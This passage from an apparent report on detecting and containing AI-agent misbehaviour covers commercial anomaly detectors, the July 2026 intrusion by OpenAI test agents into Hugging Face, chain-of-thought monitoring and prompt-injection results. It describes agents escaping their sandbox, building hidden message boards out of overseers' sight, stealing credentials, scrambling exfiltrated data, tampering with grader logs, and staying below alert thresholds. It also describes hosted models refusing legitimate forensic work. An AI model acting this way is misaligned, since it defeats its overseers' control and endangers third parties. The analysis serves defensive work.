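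Snowflake also had three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those DAAD had classified as harmless. People then examined the cases on which the models disagreed. Unlike the review of the 610 sessions, this procedure can uncover attacks that DAAD missed. But Snowflake doesn't report how many it uncovered, and people wouldn't have examined an attack that all three models missed.

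DAAD now processes about 18,000 of Snowflake's internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. Even if every flag were a false alarm, its false-positive rate could hardly be above 0.2%. This is far lower than TraceAegis's roughly 3% on the clinic runs or XGBoost's 7.1% on RAS-Eval, although the sessions are too different for a direct comparison. A detector can also have a low flag rate because it misses attacks, and Snowflake does not report DAAD's recall.

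In its post on the 610 sessions, Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast models but does not describe a test. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which makes it a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If 1% of sessions were attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

### Google's statistical first pass

Google also uses a lightweight stage to select sessions for a language model, but this stage looks for unusual statistics. The product, Agent Anomaly Detection, first appeared in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. In September it was in private preview, open only to customers Google admits. It covers agents built with Google's development kit and running on Google's platform. Operators must record the full prompts and responses, which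 OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models search the traffic for outliers. A language model then reads the unusual sessions and explains its verdict. A third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. The analysis runs outside the agent's workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

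Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its `list_inventory` tool with one offset after another until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call causes an error or explicitly breaks a policy.

Suppose the catalogue has 20,000 items, so the agent makes 200 calls. If ordinary sessions average 4 calls, with a standard deviation of 3, this session is (200 − 4) / 3 ≈ 65 standard deviations above the mean. The first layer can flag the session from the call count without interpreting the conversation. The language model then identifies the changing offsets in the exchange as systematic scraping. The system reports resource exhaustion with a severity of "Critical" and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's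 access to the tool, adding authorisation checks for bulk requests and setting an alert for large offsets.

Google Cloud defines a finding's confidence score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. If the 95% is this score, the user isn't necessarily an attacker. An employee preparing an annual stock count could get the same score for the same 200 calls, and someone would have to check whether the employee had permission, as in Snowflake's review.

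By the time a finding appears, the agent may have retrieved the whole catalogue. Developers can add code that checks findings and blocks later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed chosen limits. This makes an after-the-fact detector partly inline, so it can stop the rest of a long attack but not its first steps.

### Attacks with ordinary statistics

A scraper could evade the first layer by spreading the 200 calls over 50 sessions, since each session would then make 4 calls, the average. The detector would have to add up calls by user or network address to catch this, and the scraper could respond by using several accounts.

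An attack that changes only one argument, like the redirected email in the Berlin example, is even harder to catch. Google Cloud's language model might flag the strange address, but the first layer probably wouldn't send the session to the model. Google Cloud says this layer reduces the baseline traffic sent for further analysis, which is how the system saves money. Snowflake's first stage has to give evidence and a rationale for its verdicts, so it presumably reads the content of every session. This costs more but gives it a chance to detect the address.

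Statistics can reveal a subtler attack if the detector measures the right quantity. *Google judges an agent's intent at runtime* (2026), a post on the software catalogue APIs.io, recounts a second scenario, which Google published on 15 September 2026. A customer has ordered a $29 docking station and a $120 software licence. A company rule forbids refunds above $30 for opened digital goods, so the platform denies a request to refund the licence. The attacker then asks for eight refunds of $20 each. Each request complies with the rule, but the detector compares their $160 total with the $149 value of the order and flags the session. An administrator can then add a rule against split refunds without changing the agent.

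The eight refunds add up to $160. If the detector waited until the sum exceeded $149, it would raise the alarm only at the eighth refund, two refunds after the attacker had recovered the price of the licence. A fixed limit on the total refund for each item would have stopped this earlier without an anomaly detector, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

Both Google examples are scenarios, and Google gives no recall or false-positive rate for either. Google and Snowflake are describing products they sell or intend to sell. Snowflake's *Building the Modern AI Infrastructure Stack with Cortex AI Gateway* describes the gateway that will include DAAD. The gateway is in public preview, and DAAD is due to follow. There do not seem to be any independent tests of either detector yet. A customer could test one by planting attacks among stored sessions, then reviewing the flagged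 sessions and a sample of the rest. Google is working on a way for customers to write their own detectors and check them against past traffic.

### The cost of reading the alarms

A hypothetical firm's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day. Its security team can set the detector to flag either 0.2% of them, the upper limit of Snowflake's reported rate, or 2%. Reviewers must find the original request, the user's authorisation and the outcome, so this example assumes that each flagged session takes 15 minutes to check. It also assumes that 3.4% of the sessions flagged at the stricter setting are real cases, as in Snowflake's review, and that the looser setting finds twice as many.

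| | 0.2% flagged | 2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions per day | 20 | 200 |
| Review time per day | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| Analysts, at 6 hours of review each | 1 | 9 |
| Real cases found per day | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Review time per real case | 7 hours | 36 hours |

The looser setting takes 45 more hours of work a day and finds 0.7 more cases, or about 65 hours per additional case. This could be worthwhile if a missed case might cost the firm millions, but not if most cases are blocked attempts or minor overreach. The firm also has to be able to hire the analysts. With only one analyst, it can review 24 of the 200 sessions flagged at the looser setting, and the other 176 will wait or go unread.

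Long runs of false alarms can also make analysts read less carefully. At Snowflake's rate, an analyst clears about 28 sessions for every one they confirm, and may start clearing them by habit, much as users with approval fatigue accept every request. Snowflake requires reviewers to give a reason for each decision and keeps a record of earlier decisions. This discourages careless clearing but slows each review.

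False alarms can also harm the employees whose sessions the detector flags. Security staff and engineers do the work that most resembles an attack, so they will come under suspicion more often than their colleagues. If an alarm leads a manager to question an engineer about an ordinary repair, the engineer may next time use an agent that the company can't monitor. Snowflake tells reviewers to treat a finding as the start of an investigation, not as a conclusion about a person's intent or misconduct.

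## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: alerts on both sides

Nearly all the alarms in Snowflake's review were false, and the reviewers could take their time. When an attack is under way, the alarm has to reach someone who can stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Monitoring at both companies detected signs of trouble, but at each company an early signal did not lead to an effective response.

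OpenAI was running an evaluation based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The agents escaped their isolated environment by exploiting flaws in the server that supplied them with software packages, then looked for the benchmark's solutions at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process uploaded datasets and gained administrator-level access to internal clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the benchmark.

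### The system attacked and the system under test

The agents attacked a public service in normal use. Because that service was not itself an agent, Hugging Face could examine only the records of its servers, clusters and network, and had no prompts or reasoning to review. In those records, the agents appeared as outsiders uploading datasets.

The agents came from a research environment that OpenAI's customers never use. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them. It could record the agents' reasoning and tool calls, as well as activity on its own servers. OpenAI's lapses are therefore stronger evidence about how it monitored research than about how it monitored its products.

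### How Hugging Face noticed

A large platform's security sensors raise far more alerts than people can read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise. Correlating several of these signals revealed the intrusion. Unlike Snowflake's detector, which evaluates complete agent sessions, this model evaluates alerts that other tools have already raised. It can save analysts a great deal of reading, but it can also rank a real attack too low.

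A hypothetical example shows why correlating alerts helps. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers and its sensors record three kinds of event: a worker reads its own list of passwords and settings, requests credentials from the cloud provider, or contacts an unfamiliar server. If harmless work causes each event on 1% of the workers every day, the sensors produce 30 alerts a day. If the events are independent, the chance that all three occur on a given worker in one day is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a platform of this size would see such a coincidence about once every three years. The agents at Hugging Face caused all three kinds of event.

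The calculation fails if harmless events share a cause. A software update that reads the settings, renews the credentials and contacts a new server would trigger all three alerts on every worker it reached. Correlating alerts also requires records that can be matched, for example by worker name or the credential used. An attacker who moves between 41 workers can leave one weak signal on each.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, writes that the agents' early probes each fell below the thresholds for escalation. He co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's response team reviewed, and he asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it accordingly.

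### The missing page

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack. Willison (2026), in his post on *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls it extremely detailed. Three accounts based on the timeline explain why the response was slow but disagree on one point.

Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the security system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not rate the alert as critical or page the staff on call. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) gives the same explanation. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the signals were not correlated during the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure credits correlation with the discovery of the intrusion, which favours the first explanation, although the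 signals may have been correlated only late in the attack.

Neither the disclosure nor these three accounts give a time for the first alert or the first human response, so only an upper limit on the delay can be calculated. The event table in OpenAI's report lists the first leak of a worker's private settings at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, 13 July, which noze places after the security team had cut network access. The agents so had some access for up to about 57 and a half hours, mostly over a weekend.

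Once people got involved, they found that the attack had come in through the software that reads dataset configurations. ZenML reports that they shut it down and cut internal network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

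Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures come from noze.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | breaking into Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
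| 12 July | 3,892 | using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Much of this record was unavailable to Hugging Face during the attack. The agents directed the intrusion from a hijacked machine belonging to another company's customer. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from that machine, then matched them with its own records from the dataset workers and the programming interface. The actions of 9 and 10 July took place largely outside its systems, so its sensors could not have raised an alarm for every one of the 17,600 actions.

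Most of the actions failed. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's conclusion that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Hatagale counted only 56 actions, about 0.3% of the total, that moved stolen data out.

Hatagale concludes that a guardrail that scores one tool call at a time cannot work against an attacker who can keep trying after thousands of failures. This is convincing for blocking, since the attacker may need only one success, but the failures should help detection. If a monitor had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each of 17,600 actions, it would almost certainly flag at least one. However, a single weak alert looks like the ones ordinary work produces every day, so somebody still has to recognise that it matters.

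He also suggests replaying the recorded attack against a company's own detectors and noting which action first triggers each one. The replay should include harmless work, such as a routine data conversion, to check whether the same detectors flag that too. This would be a useful test, but a detector tuned to catch this recording might still miss an attack that took another route.

The agents' messages were also hard to read because the agents split the data into chunks, scrambled it with XOR (which anyone with the key can reverse), and compressed it. A simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Analysts recovered the rest after finding the key, which the agents had leaked in their own logs. A rule that searches outgoing traffic for passwords would also have missed the scrambled ones.

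### Hosted models refuse the forensic work

Hugging Face used analysis agents built on language models to read the log, which contained thousands of commands. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of days, but it does not publish an error rate for the analysis.

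The investigators had first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hatagale names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and writes that they refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and an attacker seeking help to improve that code might have submitted the same text.

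Snowflake's reviewers had the same difficulty with flagged sessions, which they could resolve only by checking who had authorised the work. A model provider usually knows less about this than an employer does. It can't simply believe a customer who claims to be responding to an incident, because attackers would make the same claim. Hugging Face says the refusals are not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

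Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. Lee advises security teams to choose and test such a model in advance, since arranging an exception with a provider during an attack may take too long. Teams also need the computing power to run the model and people who know how well it reads logs.

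The records could mislead any model. Lee describes them as full of the agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code that responders could not distinguish from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's access. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, so it did not have to decide whether each suspicious file was dangerous.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

At OpenAI, signs of trouble appeared about six weeks before the intrusion. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but some began leaving notes for one another on the package server. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether any other agent had a copy of a missing file. The notes grew into a message board where agents exchanged requests, methods and credentials.

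| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | a team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | none reported |
| 27 June | an alert for a port sweep | responders investigated, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | an alert after the package server failed | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |
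| 19 July | an alert for unusual identity-related calls | responders stopped the evaluation and later found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's report mentions the May observation in one sentence and describes no resulting action. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The response to the alert of 27 June is harder to explain as a failure of detection. The alert was for a port sweep, which checks many machines to find out which services they offer and is often an intruder's first step. Responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym and discovered that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The agents had obtained administrator rights on that server the evening before the alert and kept them for another week. Port sweeps are normal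 behaviour for an agent meant to practise hacking, which may have made the alert seem less serious, but OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons.

The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used, and it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the replacement server came online, an agent had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Other agents built a new message board by writing messages into folder names. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised that the original board existed or why it mattered.

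OpenAI reports no alert for the intrusion at Hugging Face itself, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation likewise said OpenAI had not noticed the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

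The alert of 19 July came from a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company on 20 July so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the breach. OpenAI learned from this exchange that its agents were responsible, which Willison calls his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in their own records. Each company held part of the evidence for days before the two compared what they had.

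Most of this history comes from the two companies. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and it also had METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, assess the agents' behaviour. Outsiders can use the times in OpenAI's event table for some checks, but they can't tell whether the table lists every early warning.

### From action to containment

The time from an attacker's action to its containment covers four steps. The action must produce a record that the monitor can read, the monitor must turn that record into an alert, the alert must reach a person, and the person must stop the activity. A faster detector shortens only the second step.

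| Interval | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI, 5 July | OpenAI, 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to record | no figure, though some records arrived only when responders retrieved the agents' logs | no figure | no figure |
| Record to alert | no figure | about 9 days, including the interval above | no figure |
| Alert to person | no figure, but the system paged nobody at first | no figure | 5 hours 34 minutes, including the interval below |
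| Person to containment | no figure | the same day | included above |

The nine days run from 26 June, when agents obtained administrator rights, to 5 July, when responders opened a security incident. This figure makes the sensors look weaker than they were, because the alert of 27 June fired within about a day. People received that alert but decided against containment, so the fourth interval lasted until the server failed.

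On 19 July, the alert fired at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI doesn't say when someone first read the alert, so it's impossible to tell how much of the delay passed before anyone began investigating. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets, took control of the machine running the package server and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 on 20 July.

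The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. An intruder who switched off the sensors would lengthen the first interval indefinitely, because later actions would leave no record.

Defenders might have had hours to limit the Hugging Face intrusion. The first leak occurred at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board. They first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07, almost eleven and a half hours after the leak. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrative access across several clusters. A response within an hour would probably have come too late to keep the first credentials secret, but it could have prevented most of what followed. A monitor that holds each operation until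 it reaches a verdict, as AgentBouncer does, might have stopped the leak.

### A second model reads the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they choose an action. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model checks this text and the tool calls for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors check for deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to bypass security controls, among other things.

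An agent's reasoning can reveal the purpose of an ambiguous action. Suppose an agent requests a file from the package server. The tool-call record would look much the same whether the agent needed a software library or was testing a way onto the internet. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the server might fetch outside pages and that one of them could contain the benchmark's solutions, the monitor would have strong evidence of the second purpose before the agent reached another company's systems.

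Before July, OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly when its staff used models for programming, and did not focus on the research runs that led to the intrusion. During one of the training runs behind the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. OpenAI found this only weeks after it was recorded, when it reviewed reasoning and actions from millions of past runs.

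Some agents had also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders by tampering with their outputs or message logs, and they described these attempts openly in their reasoning. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

The method works only if the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing, and developers must avoid training a model in ways that teach it to hide its intentions. The monitor also needs access to the reasoning text. Claude Code's exported records leave out its extended reasoning, so a customer could not reproduce OpenAI's method from those records alone.

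OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. If the breach began with the leak on 11 July, the team would have been paged before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had reached the internet and built their second message board, so there was already substantial activity to detect.

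However, OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the agents had done, and it does not report the monitor's performance on other incidents or its false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a monitor that paged staff about every run would also have caught this one. The report makes a similar claim for auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's programming tool in which another model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident, but the report again gives no figures for harmless runs.

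### A false-alarm rate that would make the claim testable

OpenAI does not publish how many runs its monitor reads, so suppose it is 100,000 a day. If staff need 30 minutes to check each page and can spare five hours a day, they can handle 10 false pages. The false-positive rate would then have to be at most

f = 10 / 100,000 = 0.01%

or one harmless run in 10,000. As with XGBoost, demonstrating such a low rate would take about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

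The choice of harmless runs would matter as much as their number. In an evaluation like ExploitGym, the setting where this incident began, an agent that behaves properly still plans an attack because that is its task. Testing the monitor on ordinary programming work could therefore make it look much better than it would be in that setting. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks ten times and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those runs, one evaluation would produce about 90 false pages.

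A fair test would keep the monitor and its threshold unchanged, run the monitor on every session from several weeks in the original order, and count all the pages it sent before the breach. It would also include incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor.

OpenAI could reduce the monitoring load by prioritizing the runs most likely to go wrong. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to take part. These patterns were measured only after the incident, so OpenAI would still have to monitor a random share of other runs in case the next incident starts differently.

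On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders had an alert, the name of the evaluation and evidence of the message board, and they let the run continue. The claim that a page would have prevented the intrusion assumes that a later team would have stopped the run.

### New rules for paging and pausing

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most serious alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

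Under this rule, people pause an evaluation if they are uncertain, whereas on 27 June it continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. If both time limits were met, people would decide to pause within about an hour of detection, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. That hour excludes the time the monitor takes to detect the activity and the time needed to shut down a run. To speed up shutdown, OpenAI is building tools that can halt all evaluations of a certain type at once. It is also working on a way to end them automatically if nobody answers the page.

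OpenAI plans to set severity levels in advance for behaviour such as unauthorised communication between agents, and to name the people who can order a pause. This addresses what went wrong in May, when an observation reached a team but apparently not the leaders who could have acted on it. OpenAI also aims to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning to every workload in which a model has tools, but was still rolling this out in August.

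ZenML reports that Hugging Face now raises critical alerts for certain patterns of activity and flags tokens used from an unexpected place. The second check could have caught stolen credentials being used on the agents' outside machine, even though the credentials were valid.

Lee and OpenAI also favour decoys, such as a false password that no legitimate program needs. If someone tries to use it, the alert is much more likely to be real than one for an ordinary port sweep, so the system can page a person without waiting for other signals. Lee argues that agents struggle to tell decoys from real credentials. A decoy raises no alarm if the attacker never touches it, and a company's own security scans may set it off unless staff exclude them.

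The pausing rule will disrupt research if the monitor is often wrong, because every alert that staff cannot resolve in half an hour interrupts an experiment. Researchers under pressure to finish their work will then have a reason to ask for a higher threshold. OpenAI's report does not say how often the new monitor has paged anyone or how many runs staff have paused because of it.

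## The same attacks with training alone and with safeguards added

OpenAI added monitors after the Hugging Face intrusion, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to be aligned as the main defence against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. For prompt injection, a developer can measure how much training and runtime safeguards each contribute by running the same attacks twice, first on the model alone and then with the safeguards on. Anthropic publishes both sets of results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

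### Training a model to resist injected instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any text that arrives through a tool. They generated conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and taught the model to answer as if that text were absent. They also included lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, so that the model would not learn to ignore all such instructions.

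Other researchers fine-tuned models on attacked inputs. *StruQ* (2024) puts the user's request and the outside data in separate sections, marked by reserved tokens that the application strips from the data. Its training examples have instructions hidden in the data section, and the target answer follows only the user's request. *SecAlign* (2024) adds an unwanted answer to each example. In the Berlin case, the input might be the employee's request plus a hotel page that asks for a passport scan. The wanted answer is an ordinary booking call, and the unwanted one is an email with the scan. Training raises the probability of the booking call relative to the email. The model still reads the hotel page in the same sequence as everything else, so an attack with unusual wording may still succeed.

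Developers now generate attacks for training automatically. OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play by rewarding the model for attacks it found, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time and its successor, Astra, failed 0.21% of the time, an 18-fold improvement. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

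Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains little of that gap. A more likely reason is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, so Astra had already been trained on attacks of that style. The models also rank differently on the two kinds of test. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna resisted OpenAI's indirect attacks best, with a failure rate of 2.94%. When Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna did worst, at 43.9% after 15 attempts compared with 20.0% for Sol.

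### Claude Opus 5 in three settings

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reports tests of two runtime safeguards. Probes inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic used both safeguards, a combination it calls auto mode, in the browser test but only the probes in the coding and computer-use tests.

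In those two tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. In the browser test, professional testers supplied the attacks, and each scenario had 10 attempts. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, alone → with safeguards |
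|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 → 15 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 → 4 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 → 11 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 → 8 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 → 1 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 → 1 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 → 0 |

In coding, upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced successful attacks more than adding probes to Opus 4.8 did. Without probes, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8 with probes. In the browser, adding safeguards helped more than upgrading the model, as attacks succeeded 0.08% of the time against Opus 4.8 with auto mode and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 alone. The classifier for outgoing calls may explain the browser result, but the tests differ in too many ways for the table to show this.

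The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the zero success rate to the model, but that result applies only with auto mode on. No attack succeeded in 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.2%. Repeated attempts in one scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count scenarios. Even with no breach in 129 scenarios, about 2% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

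The attackers could optimise their attacks on the test scenarios and had many attempts, which Anthropic considers unusual outside a test. But in the coding test, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models before trying them on Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Attackers who adapt to a detector generally reduce its detection rate below the published figure.

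Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Refusing a user's malicious requests is a different skill from resisting instructions hidden by a third party, and without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused such requests in agent tasks less often than any other model tested.

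OpenAI reports that Astra scored 8.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark with safeguards enabled, but it publishes no figure for the model alone on the same attacks. For GPT-5.5, the news site VentureBeat found only one robustness score against known attacks. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on a Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts without safeguards, but comparing this with Astra's 8.5% would be misleading because the tests differ. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, and the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other.

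### Two layers and repeated attempts

Suppose an attack fools the model with probability a, and the monitor catches a share d of the attacks that do. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then

a(1 − d)

With a = 2% and d = 90%, this is 0.2%. An attacker with n independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

Over 100 attempts, that comes to about 18%. Without the monitor it would be 87%.

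Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real rates are lower because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The published average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios, and an operator can't tell in advance whether their own product resembles the vulnerable one or the other 13.

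Repeated attempts can also get past a safeguard. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so a single-attempt test would have understated the remaining risk.

These formulas assume that a caught attempt has no consequences for the attacker. The result changes if the operator shuts the attacker out the first time the monitor catches an attack that fooled the model. Attempts that the model resists change nothing, so the outcome depends only on the first one that fools it. The monitor misses that one with probability 1 − d, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 1 − d, or 10% in the example, even with unlimited attempts.

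Better training would not lower this limit, but it would make the attacker wait longer and reduce the success rate over a fixed number of attempts. The limit helps an operator only if someone acts on the first alarm and can recognise the attacker on the next attempt. An attacker who plants instructions on web pages can move to a new address each time. The limit also disappears if the attacker can test attacks elsewhere, for instance by renting the same model and building a copy of the product.

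### When both layers miss the same attacks

The share d has to be measured on attacks that fool the model, because a monitor's recall on all attacks can be much higher. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 different attacks, 20 of which fool the model, and the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000. Its recall is 90%, but d depends on how many of the 20 are among the 100 it missed.

| Model-fooling attacks that the monitor misses | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 independent attempts |
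|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 20 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10 of 20 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 20 of 20 | 2.0% | 87% |

In the last row, the monitor still catches 90% of all attacks but adds no protection, because the model would have resisted those attacks anyway.

Anthropic's probes examine incoming data, and its tool-call classifier examines outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that the two therefore fail independently. Checking at different points helps but does not guarantee independence. An email that reads like a routine supplier request could fool the model and look harmless to the probes. If the agent then sent the supplier an ordinary-looking reply containing the confidential price, the classifier might accept that too.

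In the coding test, adding probes reduced successful attacks on Mythos 5 from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000 attempts, while the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The difference is small enough to be chance. The same kind of safeguard removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on Opus 5. A monitor's benefit can vary greatly between models, so developers have to measure it for each one.

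Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, used an attacker that combined many known techniques. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The older safeguards cut successful attacks on the two Sonnet models by about 22%, but cut those on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, by only 5%. Anthropic made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure, so the reduction for Opus 4.5 could be noise. Training may also have already stopped the attacks that the older safeguards could recognise, which would explain the pattern. Haiku 4.5 fits this explanation less well, because attacks succeeded against it more often than against Opus 4.5, yet the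 older safeguards did little for it either. The improved safeguards cut successful attacks on all four models by 80–86%, so a better monitor can catch attacks that training doesn't stop.

A monitor is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model if it uses different information, as a provenance rule does. A second language model that reads the same email may be misled by it just as easily.

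### Speed, evidence and cost

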